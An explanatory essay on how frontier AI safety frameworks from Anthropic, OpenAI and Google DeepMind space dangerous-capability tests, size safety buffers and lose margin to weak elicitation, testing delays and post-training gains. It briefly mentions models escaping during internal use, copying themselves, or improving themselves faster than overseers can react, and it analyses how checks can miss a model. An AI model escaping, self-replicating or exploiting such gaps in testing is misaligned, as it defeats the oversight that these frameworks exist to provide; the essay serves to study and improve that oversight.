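# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Space Their Capability Checks, and the Size of Capability Jump They Can Absorb

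## How capability checks, danger thresholds and safety margins work together

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Typical examples are helping an amateur build a biological weapon, attacking critical computer systems, and automating AI research. Anthropic (2023) published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A slightly different group of nine covered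 when or how often to test models.

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs to know that a model is approaching a threshold before the model crosses it. The developer has to learn this from occasional tests, and the model keeps improving between them.

### Why the checks come at intervals

Anthropic's first policy lists practical obstacles to testing a model continuously as it trains. Developers train models in discrete sizes rather than growing one model smoothly, so ability increases in steps. Stopping to test a model partway through training takes effort. Serious tests are also slow, because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first, which means training it further on chosen examples.

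Testing can be slow. METR's *Resources*, a collection of testing materials, includes a procedure that METR hopes a small, experienced team could complete within a month. Automated tests are much quicker, but running them often can take a lot of computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* quotes a 2024 observation by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluation costs "may even surpass those of pretraining", the long main training run, when developers test many saved versions of a model. Perlitz and colleagues also cut the computing needed for one large test suite by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order, so frequent testing need not take so much computing. But ranking models is easier than finding out whether a particular model could walk a novice through making a pathogen. Anthropic's policy allowed it to run a less demanding test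 first, and the thorough one only if the first showed warning signs.

A low score midway through training is also weaker evidence of safety than the same score at the end. The model has not yet gone through its later fine-tuning stages, and its performance may not rise in proportion to the computation used.

A single test just before release would come too late for some risks, because a model can be dangerous to hold before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic calls these containment risks. An attacker might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a sufficiently capable model might escape during internal use. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped design the first frameworks, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers need to handle weights much more securely before a leak would be catastrophic, because a leak undermines the other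 measures they might take. A test in the week before launch can still stop the launch, but the weights may already have been on poorly secured servers for weeks.

### A flood warden's version of the problem

Suppose houses beside a river flood when the water reaches 500 centimetres. A warden reads the gauge once an hour and raises the alarm at any reading of 440 or more. In the frameworks' terms, 500 is the capability threshold, 440 is the warning level, and the 60 centimetres between them are the safety buffer. The hour between readings is the evaluation interval.

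At noon the river stands just short of 440 centimetres, so the warden does nothing. It rises by 40 over the next hour, and at one o'clock the warden reads 480 and raises the alarm with 20 centimetres to spare. Those 20 centimetres are the remaining margin, which is the part of the buffer left when the alarm comes at the latest possible check. If the river had risen by 80, the warden would have read 520, with water already in the houses. That is overshoot, which for an AI developer means training a model past a threshold before any test has triggered the alarm.

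The scheme's implied jump bound is 60 centimetres, the largest hourly rise it can absorb wherever the river stood at the last reading that did not trigger the alarm. A bigger rise will not always cause a flood, since a river at 400 centimetres can rise by 80 and still trigger the alarm in time, but the warden is then relying on luck. Reading the gauge every half hour would not change the bound, but it would make the river less likely to rise that far between readings.

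Suppose silt in the gauge makes it read 15 centimetres low. When the warden sees 439, the true level is 454, and the tolerable rise shrinks to about 45. Weak elicitation can distort tests of AI models in the same way. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools or extra training. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test while still having the knowledge, and someone who stole the model could train the refusals away. Anthropic conceded in its first policy that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do. METR warns that its own procedure may understate a model's abilities, or overstate them if testers wrongly excuse real failures as glitches.

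Elicitation may also stop being informative at some point. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's Beth Barnes places that point where models can improve themselves, or can spend far more than the testers did on finding better ways to use their own abilities. After that, a model's failure on a test is weak evidence about what it might manage later.

A model can also become more capable after a check. Developers and users go on finding post-training enhancements, which are gains in ability that come after the main training run, for example from better tools or longer reasoning. METR published a short research report on how large a safety margin to add for these gains. Its measurements came from agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and METR thought they might be too high or too low. The test tasks may have suited those agents unusually well,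 while developers with full access to a model could probably improve it much further.

Frameworks that use numbers tend to state them as multiples, so a tenfold buffer with a fivefold interval leaves a margin of 10 ÷ 5, or twofold. Weak elicitation and later enhancements both use up that margin. If the tests miss a factor of 1.5 and later tools add another 1.5, the total is 5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 11.25, which exceeds the tenfold buffer. In general, if *k* is the interval, *e* the shortfall in elicitation, *p* the later gains and *b* the buffer, the design is safe only while *k* × *e* × *p* is no larger than *b*. The buffer must also cover any training that continues during testing, which Anthropic gave as its reason for making the buffer larger than the interval.

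### Effective compute

The sum above works only if all the quantities share a unit. The early frameworks mostly used some form of compute, and Anthropic chose effective compute.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is convenient for scheduling tests because a developer can count it during training and decide in advance where to stop.

Researchers can also predict one measure of a model's quality rather well from compute. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its prediction error, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. In simplified form, the law is *L* = *a* × *C*^(−*α*), where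 *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *α* are constants fitted to past training runs. Each fourfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage.

In an invented example with *α* at 0.05, training with one unit of compute gives a loss of 2.40, four units give 2.24, and sixteen give 2.09. The developer then finds a better training method that reaches 2.09 with only four units. The older method would have needed sixteen, so the new model has an effective compute of sixteen, four times what the same compute gave before. Compared with the one-unit model, the new model used four times as much compute but has sixteen times the effective compute. Under a testing schedule based on raw operations, this would count as one fourfold step, although effective compute has grown by two fourfold steps.

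Anthropic defines effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It proposes tracking effective compute through measures of capability such as loss on a test set. This is a reasonable way to make the schedule of checks account for better methods, but converting their gains into compute is imprecise. Some methods help more at one scale than at another, or improve only one skill, so the result depends on the scale and skill the developer measures. Loss on ordinary text is also a poor guide to what tools or fine-tuning add, and Anthropic scheduled separate checks at set time intervals to catch those gains.

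### What the interval limits and what the buffer assumes

People use "jump" to mean either the increase in compute between two checks or the rise in dangerous capability that results. The developer controls the increase in compute, because it can halt a training run and test the model, but it doesn't control how much dangerous capability rises and finds out only afterwards.

An evaluation interval limits only how much compute can increase between checks. The safety buffer rests on an assumption about capability, namely that one interval's increase in compute will not take a model from just below the warning level to beyond the danger threshold. Stating the interval and the buffer in the same unit can obscure this assumption. Anthropic's first policy set a fourfold interval and aimed for a sixfold buffer, both in effective compute, so the buffer appears large enough to cover the interval.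 But confirming that a test gives a sixfold warning requires knowing what a model with six times the effective compute could do, which was uncertain.

In the AXRP interview, Barnes said the field has plenty of scaling laws for loss, but "we don't know what the relationship between web text loss and risk is". Barnes said the biggest bottleneck was finding a good measure of dangerous capability, which a developer could plot against compute to work out how early a warning must come. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on rules for advanced models, had raised the hope of scaling laws for dangerous capabilities, which would let developers predict those capabilities before training. Developers had to choose the numbers in their frameworks before there was much evidence on whether equal steps of compute bring equal steps of capability.

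Barnes also suggested ways to build a buffer that aren't measured in compute. Testers could make the task easier, so that a model passes the easy version some time before it could do the real one. Or they could help the model by giving it hints, breaking the task into steps, or allowing it a very large amount of computing time. The buffer is then the gap between succeeding with help and succeeding alone. This kind of gap is more closely related to the danger people care about, but it's still unclear how much training would close it.

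### Where the idea came from

The idea of linking dangerous-capability tests to decisions about training took shape over about a year. Barnes recalls working on it from late 2022 with Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk at ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including Christiano, argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that such tests should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended testing during training and immediately after.

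ARC Evals published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. That December it became an independent nonprofit, renamed METR. The proposal recommends that a developer state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop to improve them. The policy should name the test results that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, and the protections that each capability level requires. It should also commit the developer to pause if those protections are not ready, and let outsiders check that the developer follows the policy.

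The proposal calls for procedures that catch early warning signs "promptly", but it lists the frequency of testing among the many details to be worked out before evaluations could support wider rules. It defines scaling broadly to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as larger training runs, so a developer who follows it cannot schedule tests by compute alone. ARC Evals was also not sure that anyone could build tests that give early warning without constant false alarms. A developer that widens its safety margin by setting its warning level further below the danger threshold will have to stop more often for models that turn out to be harmless.

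In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's alarm would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. This was a personal judgement, not a calculation from the checking interval and the safety buffer. Christiano's main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. Christiano also suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective compute of leading models grows, partly to reduce the risk of surprises. In the comments, someone who had helped draft Anthropic's elicitation method invited critics to argue that fourfold steps were too large and that a model could overshoot the intended limits.

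ARC Evals had once hoped for a stricter, common standard specifying which tests every developer should run, when to run them, and how to respond to the results. Barnes told AXRP that this proved unworkable because companies differed too much in what they could easily do, and any rule simple enough to write down was far more restrictive than most situations required. So the group settled for letting each developer set its own red lines and counted on outside pressure to tighten them over time.

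## September 2023: Anthropic sets a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic's board approved its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a framework, so it had no other developer's numbers to work from. Anthropic (2023) called its commitments a "current best guess" in *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* and expected to correct them as it learned more.

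The policy uses a scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to add much risk. A model would reach the next capability threshold, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

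Anthropic promised to have tighter security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, so the tests have to give warning during training.

### When Anthropic had to test

Anthropic committed to testing for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to checking every three months for gains from fine-tuning and better tools. By May 2024, it was measuring the fourfold rise from its most recently tested model, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

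When a staff member posted Anthropic's reflections on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the three-month rule applied during training or only afterwards. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, the company's chief executive said the computation available to AI was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, computation grows fourfold in eight months but only about 1.7-fold in three, so applying the three-month rule during training would have brought many checks forward. But Anthropic described the rule as re-testing its most capable model to account for fine-tuning gains, which suggests that only the fourfold rule applied during training.

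Anthropic committed to doing some fine-tuning before each mid-training check, and relied on the safety buffer to cover capabilities that tests of a partly trained model might miss. It said that at high safety levels it might do the full fine-tuning before every check.

### From a sixfold buffer to a margin of 1.5

Anthropic made its sixfold buffer larger than its fourfold interval "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". The company did not publish a calculation of how much room this leaves, but dividing six by four shows that effective compute can grow another 1.5-fold after an evaluation is due before it exceeds the buffer.

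Let *T* be the effective compute at which a model would reach the capability threshold. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at *T*/6. If a model is just under *T*/6 when testers check it, the alarm doesn't go off and training continues. The next check comes after a fourfold rise, at 4*T*/6, or two thirds of *T*, and this time the alarm goes off. The remaining margin is *T* ÷ (4*T*/6) = 1.5, meaning the model would reach the threshold at 1.5 times its current effective compute.

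The implied jump bound is the full sixfold distance, of which the schedule alone uses up a factor of four.

A margin of 1.5 is the worst case. If the model was further below the alarm at the last quiet check, more room is left when the alarm finally goes off:

| Effective compute at the last check without an alarm | Effective compute at the next check | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| Just under *T*/6 | *T* × 0.67 | 1.5 |
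| *T*/8 | *T* × 0.50 | 2 |
| *T*/12 | *T* × 0.33 | 3 |
| *T*/24 | *T* × 0.17 | 6 |

If a model is equally likely to start anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale, the margin will be at least threefold half the time. But Anthropic would not know where in the range the model had started, so it could safely count on only a 1.5-fold margin.

### What the margin has to cover

That 1.5 has to cover growth during testing (*g*), the shortfall in elicitation (*e*) and later gains (*p*) together, so *g* × *e* × *p* can be at most 1.5. If the three factors are equal, each can be at most about 1.14, a margin of 14 percent.

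Testing time alone could use up the margin. Suppose a training run uses the same number of chips throughout, so its compute grows by the same amount each day. It reaches *T*/6 on day 15, 4*T*/6 on day 60 and *T* on day 90. Testers begin the second check on day 60 while training continues. If they need 20 days, compute grows by a factor of 1.33 during the test, leaving a factor of about 1.13 to cover both weak elicitation and later gains. If they need a month, as a team following METR's procedure might, the model reaches the threshold on the day they finish.

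Weak elicitation was a problem in Anthropic's first full round of tests under the policy, on the Claude 3 models released in March 2024. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, the strongest of them, Claude 3 Opus, did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design. Anthropic took this as a sign that it might not have drawn out the newer model's full ability. It said its thresholds included extra margin for weak elicitation, but it didn't estimate how much ability the tests had missed.

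In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post from October 2024, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team described a round of tests with "significant under-elicitation". They added that the model was far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have carried it across. This is reassuring about the model tested, but less so about a model that falls just short of triggering the alarm, whose margin at the next check could be as small as 1.5-fold.

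Anthropic built part of the allowance for post-training gains into the threshold itself. A model counts as ASL-3 if it already has the dangerous ability, or if it would gain that ability through extra work costing less than 1 percent as much as its training, using the best techniques known at the time. The definition does not cover techniques invented later, so only the remaining margin and the next three-monthly test protect against gains from those. Testing every three months limits how long such gains can build up unnoticed, but Anthropic gave no estimate of how large they might become in that time.

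A finished model has more of the buffer left than one still in training. If it was just under *T*/6 when Anthropic tested it, the whole sixfold buffer is available to cover weak elicitation and later gains, because no further training has used any of it.

However, the fourfold rule could also leave a larger model untested. Suppose the last tested model was just under *T*/6 and its successor has 3.9 times as much effective compute. The successor is at about 0.65*T*, well above the alarm threshold, but no compute check is due yet. Under the letter of the rule, Anthropic could release it with a margin of about 1.54 and not test it for dangerous capabilities until the next three-monthly round.

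### Turning the buffer into a test score

Testers can't observe *T*/6 directly, so Anthropic had to define its alarm threshold as a test score. It did this in most detail for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and survive without human help. The tests are tasks simpler than full self-replication in the real world, and each would take a competent human expert roughly two to eight hours.

The model gets ten tries at each task and passes if it succeeds once. Passing at least half of the tasks triggers the alarm. Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders, so in that version the model had to pass at least three to trigger it.

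Anthropic set the threshold at one success in ten because someone could probably improve such a model until it succeeded far more often. The rule therefore allows for weak elicitation and later gains. Anthropic called the 50 percent mark a conservative choice that would implement the safety buffer.

Under their instructions, testers could spend up to about $1,000 of computing on each try, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. They could spend more if they knew of efficiency improvements they had not yet built. Someone also had to read the records of the model's attempts and explain its failures, in case it had got stuck in a loop or given up early.

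Ten tries per task give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the true rate on a task is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If the model has this rate on all five tasks and each try is independent, it would set off the alarm about 77 percent of the time. That falls to about 32 percent for a true rate of 5 percent and rises to about 99 percent for a rate of 20 percent. So the check would have nearly a one-in-four chance of missing a model with the 10 percent success rate that Anthropic had in mind. If the missed model was already past the alarm by a factor of more than 1.5, a fourfold rise would take it beyond the threshold before the next check.

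### Does half of the tasks mean sixfold?

Neither the policy nor the Claude 3 model card contains a calculation linking the 50 percent mark to a factor of six. To establish the link, researchers would have to plot the share of tasks passed against effective compute and know where on that curve a model becomes dangerous.

The results for Claude 3 Opus add little to such a curve. Anthropic reported that the model failed at least three of the five tasks and so did not set off the alarm. The testers used a simplified version of some tasks and sometimes stopped before ten tries when the outcome was already clear. This was a sensible way to save effort, but the results show only that the model was below the alarm, not whether it was a twofold or a tenfold step below.

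The meaning of the 50 percent mark is also somewhat unclear. In the main text of the policy, Anthropic defines the ASL-3 autonomy ability as a 50 percent success rate on the listed tasks, but in the appendix it treats 50 percent as the early warning. If the same score marks both the warning and the ability, there is no buffer between them.

Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* tried to reconcile the two passages. One suggested the real threshold was success on half of all tasks of this kind, and the five listed tasks were a small sample. But then a model at the threshold should pass about half of the sample too, so the test might not detect the danger in advance. The commenter thought the one-in-ten rule might still make the test conservative enough to serve as a warning.

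Anthropic's staff called the alarm the yellow line and the threshold the red line. In the discussion of Anthropic's reflections, one reader guessed that the yellow line was supposed to be at least six times lower in effective compute. The staff member who had posted the text instead described a yellow-line test as an easier version of a red-line test, for example with one step left out, so that any model that fails it would also fail the harder one. Like the easier tasks that Barnes suggested, such a test should raise the alarm before a model becomes dangerous, but it is unclear how long before.

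In September 2023, Anthropic had not yet set threshold scores for biology or cyberattacks. It had set some by the time of Claude 3, and said it had set the biological ones relatively low because experts found it hard to define a clear pass or fail. A model would cross one biological threshold if people without expert knowledge answered questions over 25 percent more accurately with the model than with Google alone. It would cross another if it showed a 25 percent jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of questions.

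An alarm of that second type depends on how much the latest model improved, not on how close it is to being dangerous. If each new model became the baseline for the next, a series of 20 percent improvements would never set it off. Anthropic did not express either biological alarm as a distance in effective compute.

### What happens after an alarm

If the safeguards for the next level are ready when a capability check triggers the alarm, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they aren't, it pauses training and assesses how dangerous the model actually is. Rules 2a to 2d set out what it does next, depending on the result.

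Rule 2a applies if the test was too conservative. Anthropic must confirm that the model is not close to ASL-3 risk and that the test left a buffer of more than sixfold. It then builds new tests, revises the policy with the board's approval and resumes training. Some rule like this is hard to avoid because, as METR had pointed out, tests can raise false alarms.

But the rule is difficult to apply. Whether an alarm is false or well-timed, the testers see much the same thing, a model that has passed half of the tasks and isn't yet dangerous. To tell the two apart, Anthropic has to judge whether the threshold is six times away or, say, ten times away, and nobody had measured that distance. The new tests would also raise the alarm later than the old ones, so a mistake could shrink a buffer that was already the right size.

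The judgement would also come at an awkward time, with a training run on hold. Anthropic explained in 2024 that it set its test thresholds in advance partly so that commercial pressure would not lead anyone to relax them. It conceded that such thresholds might be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". Rule 2a requires board approval, which gives some protection against a hasty decision, but the board would depend on the same uncertain estimate.

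Rule 2b covers the outcome Anthropic had planned for, in which the model has set off the alarm and is close to but still below the threshold. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next safety level in its policy and put that level's security measures in place. The company promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford such a pause.

Rule 2c is the plan for an overshoot. If the model has already passed the threshold during training, Anthropic immediately locks down access to its weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others then meet to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to delete. After a detailed review, Anthropic changes the policy to make a repeat less likely, for example by testing more often. These steps limit later damage, but they can't make up for any period in which the weights had too little protection.

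The last rule, 2d, covers models already in use. If it becomes clear that a model can pass the tests and that weak elicitation had hidden this, Anthropic stops offering it to new customers and looks for serious risks among existing uses. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw the model, "given the safety buffer". That is reasonable for a finished model that Anthropic had tested, since the full sixfold buffer would still be there to absorb the error. But an untested successor with 3.9 times the effective compute could have a margin of only about 1.54-fold, which makes the expectation much less reasonable.

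### A twofold interval for more dangerous models

Anthropic said that higher safety levels might require more frequent testing, for example after every twofold rise in effective compute instead of every fourfold rise, or a buffer larger than sixfold to allow for the pace of post-training improvements.

Cutting the interval to twofold or raising the buffer to twelvefold would double the remaining margin, from 1.5-fold to threefold. With a twofold interval and the same sixfold buffer, a model just below the alarm at *T*/6 would reach *T*/3 by the next check. With a fourfold interval and a twelvefold buffer, a model just below the alarm at *T*/12 would also reach *T*/3. The shorter interval requires twice as many rounds of testing for the same multiplicative increase in compute. The larger buffer triggers the alarm earlier, so the company either needs its safeguards sooner or has to pause for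 longer.

### Finding the threshold on the compute scale

All of these calculations rely on *T*, which someone has to estimate before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it was unclear how much scaling would bring a significant risk of catastrophe, and that there was a real risk that the next generation of models would qualify as ASL-3.

Overestimating *T* reduces the margin, as weak elicitation does. Suppose Anthropic sets the alarm at what it believes is *T*/6, but the dangerous ability arrives sooner than expected, only threefold above the alarm. A model just under the alarm is then at *T*/3. The next check comes at 4*T*/3, when the model is already a third past the threshold, even if the tests are perfect and take no time. Whenever the true distance is less than fourfold, a model can go from no alarm to overshoot in a single interval. There may also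 be more than one *T* to estimate, because skill in biology, hacking and autonomous action may each become dangerous at a different amount of compute.

*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* describe the general trend of AI improvement as predictable, but the moment when AI will acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one, as very hard to predict. Amodei compared the situation to a car industry in which each new model might spontaneously develop a new and dangerous power. Frequent testing is a sensible response to this uncertainty, but the uncertainty is also the main reason to doubt the buffer, because it makes any particular number hard to justify.

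Before each training run, Anthropic also planned to forecast the new model's abilities, including the chance that it would reach the next level. Anthropic said that these forecasts were not firm commitments and served only to inform people such as its executives and board, so a forecast of a large jump would not have required an extra check.

Without a good estimate of *T*, the tests could still give some warning, but Anthropic could not show that it would come with the full sixfold buffer. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that the scaling laws behind dangerous capabilities would ideally be smooth, so that it could predict when those capabilities would appear. It hoped to make such predictions precisely in future, but reported that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the next generation unusually hard to anticipate. That October the company dropped the sixfold buffer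 in a revision that *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called "more flexible and nuanced".

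## December 2023 to 2024: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others choose their own steps

Other developers chose their own numbers instead of adopting Anthropic's. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023, with a shorter interval than Anthropic's and no stated buffer. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, with a longer interval and a buffer no larger than that interval.

### OpenAI tests at every doubling

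OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to test for dangerous capabilities "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI did not define a major breakthrough or specify which earlier model the doubling is measured from, although according to a summary of the policy quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it would test at every doubling during training runs.

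Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the effective compute of the last one it tested. The run lasts 100 days and uses the same number of chips throughout, so the new model reaches the old one's effective compute on day 10. Under OpenAI's rule, testers would check the new model at two, four and eight times that amount, on days 20, 40 and 80. Under Anthropic's fourfold rule, they would check it once during the run, on day 40.

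The shorter interval gives testers less time for each round. If a thorough round takes a month, one that starts on day 20 will still be running on day 40, when the next is due. OpenAI would have to pause training or rely on quick automated tests for most of the checks.

OpenAI also promised demanding elicitation, to test what it called the "worst known case". Its testers would use base models with carefully written prompts and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse with no safeguards in place. Anthropic had committed only to some fine-tuning before its mid-training checks, so OpenAI's tests should have missed less of a model's ability, at least where testers already knew the relevant techniques.

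### Risk levels and forecasts in place of a buffer

With a twofold interval, OpenAI would need only a threefold buffer to match Anthropic's 1.5-fold margin. But it gave no buffer size, so nobody can calculate its margin. It relied instead on a scale of risk levels and on forecasts for early warning.

OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons category, a low-risk model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine. A medium-risk model gives existing experts meaningful help in making a known weapon. A high-risk model gives that help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A critical model could, among other things, help anyone make a known weapon.

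OpenAI could release a model only if the model's risk level after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that level was high or lower. It also promised tighter security for any model whose risk was high before safeguards.

A medium rating gives some warning that a model is approaching high. How much warning depends on how much more effective compute a model needs to get from the bottom of medium to the bottom of high. If it needs eight times as much, three of OpenAI's checks will fall within the medium level. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, the model could be low at one check and high at the next. OpenAI did not estimate these multiples, and it described its estimates of the levels as speculative.

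OpenAI can release medium-risk models, so it doesn't have to slow down when a model reaches medium. Early warning therefore depends mostly on forecasts. OpenAI's duties begin when a model reaches high or critical, or when staff forecast that it will. Forecasts carry more weight here than under Anthropic's policy, where they only informed executives and the board.

OpenAI's Preparedness team would study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, so that the company had time to put stronger security and other safeguards in place. The team would send a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, the leadership or the board could change how often the reports came. At the growth rate Amodei described, about eightfold a year, compute rises by only 19 percent in a month. But in the 100-day run above, effective compute rises fourfold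 in the month between day 10 and day 40.

OpenAI illustrated the forecasting rule with a hypothetical case. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way to prompt its models. The team updates its estimates of how ability grows with scale and predicts that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. The team asks for an urgent review, and the company halts work on the model until it has adequate safeguards.

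This case is useful because the warning comes from a post-training enhancement, which a schedule based only on training compute could miss. The buffer is also in months, which makes it easier to compare with the time needed to build safeguards. But the forecast requires a reliable relationship between scale and hacking ability, and Barnes said in 2024 that the field lacked such relationships for dangerous capabilities.

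In another of OpenAI's examples, the warning comes later. The model "has just been trained" when a monthly report raises its persuasion risk to high, and only then does OpenAI arrange the extra security. Yet OpenAI had promised to have that security ready by the time a model reached high. This is an overshoot in the terms used here, and OpenAI's procedure treats it as an ordinary case.

Mowshowitz thought the greatest danger in this approach was failing to anticipate what is coming "where something discontinuous happens". OpenAI would then be relying on a forecast from past trends that no longer held. It had planned an urgent review for fast-developing risks, but such a review can start only after someone notices the problem.

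OpenAI's own definitions describe one possible cause of such a break: a model that can carry out AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold improvement in computing efficiency. OpenAI would rate a model with this ability critical. One such discovery would cover about a whole evaluation interval without any extra computing. OpenAI warned that a burst of self-improvement could outpace people's ability to anticipate it and react.

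Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, welcomed OpenAI's general approach in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*. They later withdrew most of their praise because OpenAI's thresholds might be too high, a flaw they considered potentially fatal. Frequent testing would not fix this, because if a model becomes dangerous at the "medium" risk level, tests could rate it correctly and OpenAI's rules would still allow its release.

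### Google DeepMind makes the buffer equal to the interval

In 2023, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Google DeepMind listed this guidance as an influence, along with work by ARC Evals, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers who follow the guidance still have to decide how far apart to space their checks and how early to trigger a warning.

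Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that it was "aiming to" test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It called its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and planned "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model might reach one before the next round of tests.

Google DeepMind gave the size of the buffer in a footnote. It wanted to be confident that a model would set off the alarm while still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the threshold.

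If *T* is again the effective compute at which a model reaches the threshold, a model just under the alarm at *T*/6 will be at *T* by the next check. The remaining margin is 1.0, meaning none.

In the example from the previous section, a 90-day training run reaches *T*/6 on day 15 and *T* on day 90. A check just before day 15 finds nothing, and the next sixfold check is due on the final day of the run. If training continues during that check, the model will pass the threshold before testers have a result. Even if training stops at once, the model may already have crossed the threshold if elicitation fell slightly short.

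Some models would start from a better position than the worst case. Suppose that, at the last check without an alarm, a model is equally likely to be anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale. The typical margin when the alarm does go off is then about 2.4-fold, compared with threefold under Anthropic's numbers. In roughly 23 percent of cases, though, the margin would be below 1.5-fold, the lowest that Anthropic's schedule allows.

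### When compute and fine-tuning advance together

The calculation so far leaves out progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind set a separate limit for it, but a model can approach both limits in the same interval. In the 90-day run, the sixfold rise from *T*/6 to *T* takes 75 days, so the company's researchers would also have had two and a half months to improve their fine-tuning methods.

Google DeepMind sized the buffer for a sixfold rise in effective compute *or* three months of fine-tuning progress, so a model that gained both between two checks could overshoot the threshold even if the tests were perfect. Suppose three months of fine-tuning progress is worth a 1.3-fold rise in effective compute. Together with a sixfold rise from training, that makes a 6 × 1.3 = 7.8-fold advance, which would take a model from just below the alarm to about 1.3*T*.

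The three-month step also assumes that fine-tuning improves at a fairly steady pace. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. If three months normally brought a 1.3-fold gain, three months at triple the pace would bring a gain of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2-fold. A model close to this threshold might therefore need more frequent checks than a less capable one.

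Two details of the framework make the design a little safer. Google DeepMind wanted its tests to raise the alarm before a model was sixfold away, so sixfold is the minimum buffer. Tests that gave a ninefold warning would leave the same 1.5-fold margin as Anthropic's. The company also treated a model as already having any abilities it would gain from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and tools. If testers make that allowance well, the test result already includes some later gains, and those gains do not use up the buffer.

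### Why sixfold compute means a model 2 to 2.5 times as large

Google DeepMind estimated in another footnote that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It did not explain the estimate, but a common rule of thumb gives a similar answer. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its size (the number of adjustable values in it) multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. If a developer increases both by the same factor, computation rises by the square of that factor. A sixfold rise in computation therefore allows both to increase by the square root of six, or about 2.45.

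Better methods can explain the lower end of the range. If they contribute a 1.5-fold gain, the developer needs only four times the computation to reach a sixfold rise in effective compute, and the model grows twofold. Google DeepMind cautioned that effective compute is not directly related to model size. A developer could keep the model the same size and train it for longer.

The conversion can make a large step look small. Doubling the size of a model, for example, could take a developer most of the way to the next check. Training a model five times as large on five times as much text would take 25 times the compute and pass two check points along the way, counting one at the start.

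### What the first version had in its favour

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described Google DeepMind's framework as exploratory. The company aimed to have it working by early 2025. They wrote that existing models could not yet pose the risks it covered. If that was right, Google DeepMind had time to improve the schedule of checks before a thin margin could do any harm. But confidence that a threshold is far away also depends on tests and elicitation, and the company listed better elicitation among its tasks for later versions.

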